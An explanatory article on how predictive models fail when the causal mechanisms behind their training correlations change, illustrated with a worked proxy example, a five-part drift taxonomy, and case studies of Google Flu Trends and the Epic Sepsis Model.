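# How Predictive Models Fail When the Causes Behind Their Correlations Change

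## What a predictive model learns, and when its correlations stop holding

A predictive model uses recorded facts about a case to estimate one that nobody has recorded yet. For example, it might use a patient's blood tests to estimate the probability of infection. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021), a machine learning textbook, recounts how the astronomer Edmund Halley used birth and death records from the city of Breslau in 1693 to draw up a table for estimating the odds that a person of a given age would die within the year. The English crown was then selling life annuities, which pay a fixed sum every year until the buyer dies, at a price too low for the young and too high for the old. Halley's table supplied a better pricing formula. He had no theory of why people die when they do and didn't need one, but his estimates depended on people continuing to die at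 roughly the rates recorded in Breslau.

A predictor is a fitted model that maps inputs to an estimate of an outcome. It is a black box if its users cannot say how its inputs produce its outputs. Some of its inputs may be proxies, quantities measured in place of the ones of interest. The label, which is the recorded outcome that the model is trained to reproduce, may also be a proxy. Lecture notes on data mining from Carnegie Mellon University give the example of a judge who wants to know whether a defendant will commit violence but has data only on whether the police arrested someone for it.

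Such a predictor can work well and then fail without being changed. The general term for this problem is distribution shift, which means any difference between the training data and the data the model is used on.

### How training picks its signals

Training starts from n past cases, each with inputs x and a label y. A loss function scores how far a prediction f(x) lies from y, for instance by the squared difference, and the procedure searches for the f with the smallest average score:

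(1/n) × Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Statisticians call this empirical risk minimisation, where "risk" means the expected loss over a whole population. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) points out that the method assumes the cases a model is used on come from the same distribution as the cases it was trained on.

The formula does not refer to causes. Suppose that at noon the owner of an ice-cream kiosk on a beach wants to predict the day's sales. The number of people on the sand is a cause of sales, and the number of wrappers already in the bins is an effect. Sunglasses sales in the shop next door are neither, but they correlate with ice-cream sales because sunshine increases both. Each of these numbers can lower the average error, and training will put weight on any that does. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) makes the general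 point that a procedure that minimises average risk cannot separate causal signals from the rest.

The way people gather data can also create a correlation. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical classifier trained on photographs in which most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. The classifier learns to label animals on green backgrounds as cows and those on beige backgrounds as camels. This rule works well on similar photographs but fails on a photograph of a cow on a beach.

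More data of the same kind does not prevent this failure. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a simulation with two inputs, one of which was correlated with the outcome only through a common cause. When the sign of that correlation flipped between training and testing, the squared error rose about 18-fold, and the ratio did not shrink as the training sample grew. A complete reversal is an extreme case, so the figure does not indicate how much error typically increases. But the lack of improvement with more data distinguishes this failure from overfitting, where a model fits chance patterns in a small sample and a larger sample fixes the problem.

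### Observing a variable and setting it

A structural causal model describes where correlations come from. It is a list of assignments, one for each variable, of the form

Xᵢ := fᵢ(Pᵢ, Uᵢ)

where Pᵢ stands for the direct causes of Xᵢ (its "parents") and the Uᵢ are independent random noise. Hardt and Recht compare it to a computer program: run the lines in order and one random case comes out. Each line describes a mechanism, the process by which the direct causes of a variable fix its value or its probabilities. The causal basis of a predictor is the set of mechanisms that made the correlations in its training data hold.

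The textbook's toy program simulates exercise, weight and heart disease. Half of the population exercises, and none of those people are overweight or have heart disease. Among the others, one in three is overweight and, independently, one in three has heart disease. The probability of heart disease is therefore 1/6 overall but 1/3 among the overweight, because no overweight person exercises. If we replace the line for weight with one that makes everybody overweight, the rate of heart disease stays at 1/6, because the line for heart disease does not use weight.

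This replacement is an intervention, which means setting a variable from outside rather than observing its value. P(y | x) is the probability of y among cases that happen to have the value x, and P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y when someone sets the value to x for all cases. In the toy population, these probabilities are 1/3 and 1/6. *Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making* (2025) gives the usual reason for such a gap, a common cause that nobody has recorded or adjusted for. Hardt and Recht call this gap confounding.

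The two probabilities can also agree. In a second version of the program, weight influences exercise. Only overweight people exercise, and half of them do. The heart-disease rate is 1/6 both among people observed to be overweight and when everyone is made overweight. Making everyone slim would raise the rate to 1/3, because nobody would exercise. A model that predicts heart disease from weight could fit either population well, but a weight-loss campaign would have no effect on heart disease in the first and would increase it in the second.

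### A worked example

A small linear example, which Arjovsky and colleagues use on a different scale, shows the arithmetic. A cause C and a noise term e each have mean 0 and variance 1, and the outcome is Y = C + e. A proxy X = Y + u measures the outcome with a small error u, which has mean 0 and variance 0.25. C, e and u are independent. C and X are recorded, and the goal is to predict Y.

With C alone the best estimate of Y is C itself. It misses by e, so its mean squared error is 1. Adding X helps a great deal. Given C, the outcome scatters around C with variance 1, whereas X scatters around the outcome with variance 0.25. The best estimate weights the two in inverse proportion to those variances, 1 to 4:

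Ŷ = 0.2C + 0.8X

Its error is 0.2e − 0.8u, with a mean square of 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.2. Given enough data, training would find this formula, which puts four-fifths of its weight on a quantity that has no influence on the outcome.

Suppose the instrument that produces X later acquires a constant offset b, so that X = Y + u + b. Every prediction shifts by 0.8b, and the mean squared error becomes 0.2 + 0.64b². The error of the model that uses only C stays at 1. At b = 1, the model with X is still better, with an error of 0.84. The two models have equal error at an offset of about 1.12, and at b = 2 the model with X has an error of 2.76.

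The same calculation applies when someone raises X directly. Y does not change, although the formula predicts a rise of 0.8 for each unit of X. The weight on C also doesn't measure C's effect on Y. Raising C by one unit raises Y by one unit, although the weight is only 0.2. The prediction is still correct because X rises too and contributes the other 0.8.

Other changes give other results:

| What changes after training | Error of 0.2C + 0.8X | Error of C alone |
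|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2 | 1 |
| C varies three times as widely | 0.2 | 1 |
| X gains an offset of 2 | 2.76 | 1 |
| Y gains an offset of 2, and X follows | 0.36 | 5 |

In the last row, unlike the usual case, the model that uses the proxy does better than the cause-only model. When the outcome starts to run higher than its known cause would suggest, the proxy picks up most of the change and the cause-only model misses it. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, in their version of the example, only the cause-only rule has a finite worst-case error. The changes they allow include arbitrary changes to X, but for Y they allow only a bounded change in its noise. The guarantee no longer holds if the mean of Y can shift without limit. Whether models with causal inputs hold up better in practice is therefore an empirical question.

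*Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) proposes using a proxy while its relation to the outcome holds, dropping it when something disrupts that relation, and deciding which to do by looking at the inputs in the new setting. In the worked example, an offset of 2 in X and an offset of 2 in Y produce exactly the same joint distribution of C and X, so no test on the inputs can tell them apart. Yet the formula is nearly three times worse than the cause-only model after the offset in X and about fourteen times better after the offset in Y. The paper avoids this problem by assuming that any change is to the inputs. Without such an assumption, choosing between the models requires measuring Y.

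### Accuracy on paper

For yes-or-no outcomes, the most common measure of accuracy is the area under the curve (AUC). It is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reports the AUC of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. It was 0.91 on 894 women whose data were not used to build the model.

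The AUC depends only on how the predictions are ranked. Dividing every ADNEX probability by 100, they note, would not change the AUC, but a woman at extremely high risk would then fall far below the 10% threshold that doctors often use for advanced surgery. Calibration, the agreement between estimated probabilities and actual frequencies, is a separate property. The offset in the worked example harms calibration but leaves the ranking intact, because it adds the same amount to every prediction. An analyst who checked only the ranking would therefore find nothing wrong at b = 2.

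The choice of test cases matters just as much. Internal validation uses cases from the same source as the training data, often by holding some back at random. It can expose overfitting, which may be severe. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) repeatedly fitted a model of deaths after injury to small samples and scored each version on its own training data. The AUCs ranged from 0.7 to just under 1, compared with 0.815 for the model built on all 20,207 patients. But a random split puts the same accidental signals into both the training and the test data. According to the Carnegie Mellon notes, cross-validation within one data set will not detect a changed relationship between inputs and outcome.

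External validation tests the model on data from places or periods not used to build it. This is a stronger check, but only for the places and periods tested. Collins and colleagues expect performance to vary between hospitals, countries and years, and conclude that nobody can prove a model "always valid".

### Five kinds of causal change

The traditional way to classify shifts is by which probabilities change. Covariate shift is a change in how often different inputs occur, while P(y | x), the probability of the outcome given the inputs, stays the same. Concept drift in the narrow sense is a change in P(y | x) over time, and in the wider sense it is any change in the data. Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026) use the wider sense in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*. They object that the traditional scheme leaves out what has happened in the world, and instead sort shifts into five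 kinds by which part of the structural causal model has changed. The kiosk can illustrate each kind.

*Exogenous drift* is a change in the distribution of a variable that has no causes inside the model. For example, a hot summer brings more hot days, but sales at any given temperature stay the same. This is the causal counterpart of covariate shift. It is harmless if the model has the relationship right over the whole range, as in the second row of the table above. But most models are approximations that fit best where the training data were dense. According to the Carnegie Mellon notes, a straight line fitted to one stretch of a curve will be the wrong line for another.

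*Endogenous drift* is a change in the mechanism that determines a variable inside the system. For example, a new bus line fills the beach at temperatures that used to leave it half empty. Predictions of sales from temperature then become inaccurate, but predictions from all the direct causes of sales, including crowd size, stay accurate because those causes still affect sales in the same way. The offset in X was also endogenous drift, but it occurred downstream of the outcome.

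In *target drift*, the mechanism that produces the outcome changes. For example, the same crowd in the same heat buys fewer ice cream cones because tastes have changed. If sales don't affect any of the inputs, the distribution of the inputs stays the same.

*Confounder drift* is a change in a common cause of an input and the outcome. Suppose the kiosk's model predicts ice-cream sales from sunglasses sales and has no data on sunshine. In a grey summer, some people still buy sunglasses for holidays elsewhere or for fashion. A given number of pairs sold is therefore weaker evidence of a sunny day than before, and ice-cream sales at that number are lower on average, even though sunshine affects sales of each product as it always did.

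*Structural drift* adds or removes a causal link. For example, when a second kiosk opens, its prices begin to affect the first kiosk's sales. Barboza and colleagues give the example of a tax that begins to affect demand for a product. The distinction between structural drift and target drift is partly a matter of convention, because a new cause of sales also changes how sales are determined.

To test whether these distinctions affect accuracy, they generated artificial data streams of 20,000 cases from three causal graphs, with a change every 2,000 cases, and ran a decision tree that kept learning from new cases. Exogenous drift caused small to moderate losses in accuracy, while endogenous and target drift caused moderate to large ones. In one graph, the inputs included effects of the outcome, which protected the model, so target drift did little damage, much as in the last row of the table.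 But accuracy on that graph fell sharply when the link from the outcome to one of those effects disappeared.

The taxonomy is better at explaining a failure than at diagnosing one. Barboza and colleagues concede that distinct statistical signatures in a simulation are not enough for an analyst to tell from observations alone which mechanism changed, especially when common causes are unrecorded. Standard tests for drift also have limits.

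Sometimes the prediction itself causes the change. Performativity is the effect a prediction has on the outcome it predicts when it is published or acted on. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives examples of both self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions. A video site that predicts a visitor will like a clip displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. A traffic service that predicts an empty road sends drivers there and fills it. In both cases the prediction is a cause of the outcome, which the usual formulation of training rules out by assuming that no model can affect the data source.

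The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that people's reactions to published forecasts made economic forecasting impossible. Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon answered in 1954 that a public forecast can still come true. If the outcome is a continuous function of the forecast, y = R(ŷ), with both between 0 and 1, then the graph of R must meet the line y = ŷ somewhere, and a forecast at that point comes true. So a correct forecast exists, but the proof doesn't guarantee that a model fitted to data from before publication will produce it.

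### A basis lost, and a basis that was never there

Some predictors, unlike those above, never had the causal basis their users assumed. The Carnegie Mellon notes describe a student project that classified microscope images of biopsies as healthy or diseased. The classifier did extremely well in cross-validation but failed on new images. The pathologists had photographed the healthy and diseased tissue in separate batches, with the healthy tissue lit from the left and the diseased tissue from the right, and the classifier had learned to tell them apart by the direction of the light.

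Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, examined a public collection of about 45,000 news articles on which programs for detecting fake news routinely achieve F1 scores above 0.98 out of 1. F1 combines the share of flagged articles that are fake with the share of fake articles that are flagged. The genuine articles all came from one news agency, Reuters, and the fake ones from other outlets. A classifier that saw only the subject heading scored 1.000, because the two groups had no headings in common. Removing the headings, the agency's name and duplicate articles lowered a simple model's score only from 0.9935 to 0.9814. Differences in house style remained, spread across so many words that deleting the 1,000 most predictive ones still left a score of 0.926.

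Verma then tried the models on LIAR, a separate collection of political claims that fact-checkers had rated. The AUC fell to between 0.54 and 0.57, and no model did better than always giving the more common answer. LIAR consists of short statements rather than articles, which may explain part of the fall but doesn't explain the perfect score from subject headings.

In both kinds of failure, the model's weights and code usually stay the same, and the error log may look the same when somebody notices the problem. But a predictor that lost its basis was right for the reasons its users supposed until the causes changed, and retraining it on data from after the change may repair it. The fake-news models, by contrast, detected publishers from the start, and retraining them on more articles from the same outlets would only have made them better at that. A larger language model that Verma trained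 on the same articles scored higher within the collection but lost more accuracy when the topics changed. The fake-news models' performance held up almost perfectly from earlier articles to later ones, so an editor who checked them each month against the same sources would have seen no sign of a problem.

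## Google Flu Trends: estimating illness from web searches

Many people who fall ill search the web for their symptoms. In November 2008 Google launched Google Flu Trends, a free public service that used the volume of such searches to estimate the amount of flu-like illness in each part of the United States. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the country's public health agency, already published a weekly figure, but it lagged by one to two weeks, while Google's estimates lagged by about a day.

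The CDC's figure is the percentage of visits to a network of doctors and clinics in which the patient has a fever above 100°F (about 38°C) and a cough or sore throat. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, point out that most respiratory infections are too mild for people to see a doctor. The CDC's figure, the model's label, was therefore a proxy for the amount of flu in the population. The searches were a second proxy and, like X in the worked example above, were mostly an effect of the illness.

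### How Google selected the queries

Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues describe how they built the system in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (2009). They took the 50 million most common queries from Google's logs for 2003 to 2008 and computed each one's share of all searches in each week and place. They treated each exact string of words as a separate query, so they counted "indications of flu" and "flu indications" separately.

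The model had a single input:

logit(I(t)) = α × logit(Q(t)) + ε

Here I(t) is the share of doctor visits in week t that were for flu-like illness, Q(t) is the share of searches related to such illness, α is a fitted coefficient and ε is the error. The logit of a share p is ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of its odds.

The team chose the queries in Q by testing how well each one predicted the CDC's figures. They fitted the equation separately for each query in each of nine regions, which meant 450 million models. Each time, they fitted the equation to three-quarters of the 128 available weeks and measured how well its estimates correlated with the CDC's figures in the remaining quarter, repeating this until they had held out every week once. The average correlation was the query's score. They then added up the top-scoring queries and found that a sum of 45 gave the best fit to held-out data.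 The final regression used 1,152 data points, 128 weeks in each of nine regions. On 42 later weeks not used in the selection, the estimates had a mean correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures.

All 45 queries concerned flu, its complications and remedies, or similar illnesses. Of the next 55 on the list, 19 were unrelated to flu. Some were about high school basketball, which Americans play during flu season. The 81st query was "oscar nominations", and accuracy dropped steeply when the team added it.

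A search of this kind is almost bound to turn up such terms, because it compared 50 million candidates with only four winters of flu. If the 128 weeks were independent, the best of 50 million unrelated random series would reach a correlation of a little under 0.5 by luck. But illness levels are similar from one week to the next, so the weeks carry less information than that. If they carry only as much as 20 independent weeks, luck alone would produce a correlation of about 0.9. Requiring a fit in all nine regions makes a lucky match much less likely, as Ginsberg and colleagues note, but it doesn't rule out basketball searches, because basketball has the same season everywhere. Testing the model on held-out weeks doesn't rule them out either, because those weeks also come from flu seasons. At the time, the CDC published no figures for the rest of the year, so the team fitted the model without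 any summer weeks.

The Google Flu Trends team decided against removing unrelated queries in advance, partly because a list topped by irrelevant queries would have been a sign that the method was invalid. This check was sensible, but it could only catch queries that looked irrelevant. It would miss "symptoms of bronchitis," which seems related to flu even though people get bronchitis in winter for many other reasons.

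### The record, 2009 to 2015

Flu Trends faced its first test outside a normal winter within months, when a new strain of influenza, H1N1 or "swine flu", reached the United States in the spring of 2009. It underestimated the outbreak, although Ginsberg and colleagues had warned that worried but healthy people might inflate the estimates in a pandemic. Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, found that the national estimates stayed below the usual baseline from May to August. Each week's excess over the seasonal norm during the spring wave added up to 10.3 percentage points in the CDC's data and 0.3 in Google's. In New York City, flu-like illness reached 14.3% of emergency department visits, while the Flu Trends estimate for the state peaked at 1.4%.

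In *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (2011), Cook, Conrad and colleagues from Google and the CDC found that search volume was lower than expected in nearly every category of query in the model. Complications of flu, such as pneumonia, accounted for 42% of the model's search volume, and symptoms of those complications for another 6%. Searches for symptoms of bronchitis and pneumonia had closely followed the CDC's figures in earlier years but now fell well short of them, while searches for "symptoms of flu" still followed them. Cook and colleagues suggest that people may use different words when they have flu in summer, and that those with mild symptoms were more willing to see a doctor early in the pandemic. Either would be a change in the mechanism behind the correlation. The searches for complications may also have partly followed the winter season rather than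 flu all along, in which case that part of the model never had a causal basis.

In September 2009 Google replaced the model with one trained on data that included the spring wave. The new model used about 160 queries, and searches about flu symptoms made up 69% of its search volume, up from 8%. Its estimates followed the autumn wave closely, with a correlation of 0.985.

Google Flu Trends then began to overestimate flu. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) report in *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* that its estimate exceeded the CDC's figure in 100 of the 108 weeks from 21 August 2011 to 1 September 2013. In the first week of 2012 it was about 65% too high, but few people noticed because there was little flu that winter. In February 2013 *Nature* reported that the estimates were more than double the official figure. Olson and colleagues report that Flu Trends' national estimate for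 the 2012–13 winter peaked at 10.6% of visits, while the CDC's figure peaked at 6.1%. The largest gap in any one week was wider than the difference between these peaks, because Google's peak came three weeks after the CDC's.

Correlation, the measure Google had used to validate the system, did not reveal either failure. In the 2012–13 season the estimates explained 90% of the variance in the CDC's figures (R² = 0.90), because they rose and fell at about the right times. Like the AUC, correlation stays the same if every estimate is shifted by the same amount or multiplied by the same positive factor. The measure was also unstable for the spring of 2009. Cook and colleagues calculated a correlation of 0.29 for the original model, whereas Olson and colleagues found an R² of 0.91, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.95. The teams used slightly different periods, and Cook and colleagues left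 out two weeks of intense news coverage.

Google attributed the overestimates of 2012–13 to news coverage that had prompted healthy people to search, and in the autumn of 2013 it changed the model to dampen sudden spikes. The next winter's peak was still about 30% too high. In October 2014, Google engineer Stefansen announced a version that would take in the CDC's figures as the season progressed (*Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine*, 2014). Earlier versions had used them only for training. Google's *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends* (2015) announced the end of the public estimates in August 2015 and said the company would supply search data to research groups instead. According to MobiHealthNews' *Google Flu Trends website shuts down*, Google said the decision did not reflect a lack of confidence in the data's accuracy.

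### What Lazer and colleagues showed, and what they inferred

The best-known diagnosis is *The Parable of Google Flu*, which David Lazer, Ryan Kennedy, Gary King and Alessandro Vespignani published in *Science* in March 2014. One cause they named was "big data hubris", the assumption that large amounts of data can replace conventional measurement rather than add to it. The other was "algorithm dynamics", meaning changes Google's engineers made to the search service and changes in how people used it.

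The evidence that Flu Trends performed badly is solid, because it requires only the published estimates and the CDC's figures. One week's error predicted the next, and the size and direction of the errors varied with the time of year. Anyone who had regularly subtracted the official figure from Google's estimate would have seen this without a formal test for drift. Flu Trends was also less accurate than a model that used no search data, only the CDC's past figures and the week of the year. That model had a mean absolute error of 0.311 percentage points, compared with 0.486 for Flu Trends. Even CDC figures that were three weeks old estimated the current level better than Flu Trends did.

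The charge of hubris fairly describes how Google ran Flu Trends, because the company ignored fresh official data for years. It is less fair to the system's designers, since Ginsberg and colleagues wrote in 2009 that Flu Trends was not meant to replace traditional surveillance.

The claim about Google's own changes is an inference. In June 2011 Google reported that it had begun to suggest additional searches, so someone who typed a general query about flu might be prompted to look up treatments. In February 2012 it reported that searches for symptoms such as "fever" now returned possible diagnoses. Either feature could produce more flu-related searches from the same number of sick people. Lazer and colleagues used a public Google tool that finds queries matching a given time series. They found that searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, rose and fell with the system's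 errors, which fits their explanation. But Google never released the list of queries in the model, so nobody outside the company could check whether those queries were in it or recompute the estimates without them.

They rejected Google's explanation that news coverage had caused the errors, for two reasons. The proportional errors were already large in 2011–12, before the surge in coverage, and the 2009 model had remained accurate during earlier media panics over bird flu in 2005–06 and swine flu in 2009. The first argument is strong, but the second is weaker than it looks. Google had fitted the 2009 model to data up to September 2009, which included both panics, so the model's accuracy in those periods was partly a result of having been trained on them.

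Both explanations describe endogenous drift downstream of the outcome, like the offset in X in the worked example, but they call for different remedies because a redesigned search page lasts longer than a burst of news. After Google's fix for news spikes, the model's estimate of the next peak was 30% too high. This somewhat favours the redesign explanation, but one season isn't enough to settle the question.

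### Correcting searches with late official counts

The repair that Lazer and colleagues proposed works whichever explanation is right. In the form they tested on the 2013–14 season, with C for the CDC's figure, G for the Flu Trends estimate and t for the week, it is a regression:

Cₜ = a + b₁Gₜ + b₂Cₜ₋₂ + b₃(Gₜ₋₂ − Cₜ₋₂) + b₄(Gₜ₋₃ − Cₜ₋₃) + (an effect for the week of the year)

The bracketed terms with coefficients b₃ and b₄ are the errors that Flu Trends made two and three weeks earlier. Suppose a new search feature makes every estimate one point too high. When the official count arrives two weeks later, the bracketed term includes the extra point, and the regression can subtract it without any information about the feature. The regression can't make this correction during the first two weeks, and the correction stops working if the official counts stop.

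In *The Parable of Google Flu*, this kind of combination reduced the mean absolute error to 0.232, below the errors of both Flu Trends and the CDC-only model. In the first 30 weeks after the 2013 update, the errors were 0.211 for Flu Trends, 0.233 for a model using only CDC figures and the season, and 0.085 for the combination. The national improvement was not statistically significant over so few weeks, but the improvement across ten regions was.

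Later models included the correction from the start. Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015) introduced one in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*. It combines past CDC figures with individual search terms. Because it is refitted every week on the preceding two years of data, a term's weight falls if people stop using it. A penalty on the weights sets most of them to zero, so on average only 14 of 100 candidate terms are used in a given week.

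They ran it on past seasons, using at each step only the data available at the time. The table gives the root mean squared error of three methods, divided by the error of a naive rule that repeats the previous week's CDC figure. A value above 1 means the method did worse than the naive rule.

| Period | Flu Trends | Flu Trends plus the last three CDC figures | ARGO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 pandemic | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
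| 2010–11 | 1.11 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2011–12 | 3.02 | 1.38 | 0.81 |
| 2012–13 | 4.45 | 1.28 | 0.69 |
| 2013–14 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| 2014–15 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.44 |

Flu Trends scored well in 2009 partly because Google had fitted the revised model to part of that period. Combining Flu Trends with recent CDC figures can still give poor estimates if done carelessly. The model in the middle column combines them but leaves out the lagged errors, and it did worse than the naive rule in the two worst seasons. ARGO beat the naive rule in every period, but an unprecedented surge in searches at the height of the 2012–13 season caused errors in its estimates too. It placed that season's peak one week off, compared with about four weeks for Flu Trends.

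In *Learning from pandemics*, Mesquita, Loureiro and colleagues (2026) tried to find more reliable search terms. They used data from the 2009 pandemic, when both infection and anxiety ran high, to group 42 flu-related terms by how their search volume changed over time. Models of later flu seasons that used a selected group were more accurate and more stable than models that used every term. This selection is stricter than choosing terms that fit a few winters of data, because a term must stay linked to infection even when people are also searching out of fear.

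### A rule with one number

In *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) tested the naive rule on data from March 2007, when the original model's training data end, to August 2015, when the public estimates stopped. The rule, which repeats the latest CDC figure, had a mean absolute error of 0.20 percentage points, compared with 0.38 for Flu Trends. It has no parameters to fit and doesn't use search data, so a new virus or a redesigned web page can throw off its estimates for only a week or so at a time.

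Kandula and Shaman object that such comparisons are too favorable to the official data. The CDC revises its figures for weeks as late reports come in, and a forecaster at the time would have had only the first version. Katsikopoulos and colleagues reran their test with the first versions wherever they existed. The rule's error rose to 0.27 and Flu Trends' error to 0.42, so using the first versions narrowed the gap in relative terms but didn't close it.

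However, the naive rule can never show a rise before the CDC has measured one. Yang and colleagues also measured how well each method's week-to-week changes matched the CDC's. Over the whole period, the correlation was 0.44 for the naive rule and 0.71 for Flu Trends. Even in 2012–13, when Flu Trends' estimates of the level were badly wrong, its correlation was 0.50, compared with 0.13 for the naive rule. The searches still contained information about the direction of the epidemic, and the error came mainly from converting searches to a percentage of visits.

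Kandula and Shaman corrected Flu Trends estimates by feeding a standard machine learning model the newest estimate, along with the previous three weeks of estimates and CDC figures. The mean squared error for 2012–13 fell from 5.75 to 0.62, and in the other seasons it fell by 44%. Using the corrected estimates as an extra week of data also lowered the average error of forecasts one to four weeks ahead, from 0.76 to 0.61. *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* reports a similar gain from a constantly updated model, in which adding Flu Trends data to past flu levels reduced the error by between 16% and 53%, depending on the length of the training period.

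So a health department in 2012 would have done better with last week's official number than with Flu Trends alone, and better still with both. The advantage of Flu Trends was speed, which it lost in places that already counted patients quickly. New York City's health department, for example, collected emergency department data with a lag of about one day, and Olson and colleagues found these data as timely as Flu Trends and more accurate.

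### AI answers and the meaning of a search

Yang and colleagues warned in 2015 that a change in how search engines display health information would harm any model of this type. Google now shows AI-written answers above many of its results. EMARKETER's *AI Overviews stumble on some health queries* cites a July 2025 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center in which 65% of people who use search engines to look up symptoms or conditions said they had seen such answers. A person who gets a full answer may skip the follow-up searches that a flu model counts, and questions put to a chatbot instead do not appear in Google's search data.

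The most direct evidence of an effect comes from Xu, Du and Gardner (2026), in *Rising LLM Use Undermines Search-Based Indicators of Respiratory Hospitalizations*. They found that, across US states, rising use of large language models, the technology behind chatbots, was consistently associated with Google symptom searches becoming less useful for forecasting hospital admissions for respiratory illness. Other changes over the same period may have contributed to this association.

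If chatbots are responsible, it is probably not because searching has collapsed. Tubefilter (2026) reports an analysis by the data firms Datos and SparkToro in which traditional search made up about 10% of desktop computer use in the United States in the last quarter of 2025, the same as a year earlier, but people wrote more detailed queries. In a model that counts exact strings, as the original Flu Trends did, a sick person who types a long sentence adds nothing to the count for "symptoms of flu".

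Most of the evidence that searches still track illness predates Google's AI answers. *Evaluating Google Trends as a proxy for symptom incidence* compared searches in England with a community survey of symptoms in the winter of 2023–24, and found that the two agreed on the timing, shape and number of peaks. Google began the general release of AI answers in May 2024, in the United States.

Separating the effects of Google's changes to its search engine from changes in what the public searches for is as hard as it was in 2014. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) notes that most studies of people's exposure to AI answers mix up changes in what the search engine returns with changes in what people ask. Continual recalibration can correct for a gradual shift of either kind without identifying which kind it is, provided that both the official counts and the search data keep arriving. Delphi's *Google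 Symptoms*, the documentation for a widely available feed of symptom searches by state and county, lists the feed as inactive since 16 November 2025.

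## The Epic Sepsis Model: predicting illness from records of care

Flu Trends estimated illness from what people did about it. Much of a hospital record likewise lists what staff did for a patient: the tests they ordered, the drugs they gave and the diagnoses they billed for. The Epic Sepsis Model uses such records to predict sepsis. Epic Systems, an American company that sells electronic health record software, released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

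Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States. Antibiotics and intravenous fluids work better the sooner they start, so even a few hours' warning would be valuable. But the early signs, such as fever and a fast heartbeat, also occur in many other illnesses, and doctors often can't be sure until afterwards whether a patient had sepsis.

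*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version of the model as a penalised logistic regression. The model adds up weighted inputs from the patient's record and converts the sum to a score from 0 to 100. A penalty during training keeps the weights small. The software recalculates the score every 15 to 20 minutes throughout a hospital stay, and Epic recommends an alert threshold between 5 and 8. The inputs include antibiotics, which doctors give when they already suspect an infection.

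### A label made from bills and orders

Training such a model requires marking which past patients had sepsis and when it began. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic counted every case hospitals billed as sepsis, and set the onset at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work.

Both parts of this label are proxies. Billing practices differ between hospitals and departments and change over time. Clinical records from 409 US hospitals show no significant change in the rate of sepsis between 2009 and 2014, although billing data had suggested a rise. The onset time marks when somebody noticed the illness. Karandeep Singh, a physician and researcher then at Michigan, pointed out that Epic had in effect trained the model to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, and that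 clinicians sometimes miss it.

There are several clinical definitions of sepsis, which also use measurements of the patient. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) applied three of them to the same 198,494 hospital visits in the Mass General Brigham system and compared each with the same predictions from the second version of Epic's model.

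| Definition | Main use | What fixes the time of onset | Cases | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | A culture or antibiotics | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reports | Two signs of inflammation, with organ dysfunction | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | A culture, antibiotics and organ dysfunction | 3,881 | 0.85 |

The number of cases varies by a factor of about 2.5 and the AUC by 0.09 depending on how sepsis is defined, even though the patients and predictions are the same. An AUC for sepsis therefore means little without the definition used.

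Two of these definitions also depend on clinicians' orders. Sepsis-3 requires a suspected infection, and researchers who work from electronic records assume clinicians suspected one if the patient had both a culture (a laboratory test for microbes) and antibiotics. A patient whom nobody tests or treats therefore counts as not having sepsis, and the evaluation records a false alarm if a model correctly flags that patient.

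### The Michigan validation

In 2021 Singh and his colleagues published an external validation of the model at Michigan's academic hospital, covering 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. They defined sepsis by criteria from the CDC and Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, and used the scores the model gave before sepsis began.

By that definition, 2,552 hospitalisations (7%) involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63, lower than the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. At an alert threshold of 6, the model missed 1,709 of the septic patients (67%), yet it set off alerts in 18% of all hospitalisations, according to *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, from the NHLBI, the US government institute that supported the research. About 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would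 have had to examine eight of them to find one case.

Epic disputed the findings in a statement reported in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to flag many patients, and that doctors and nurses on a ward would use a higher one. It added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed.

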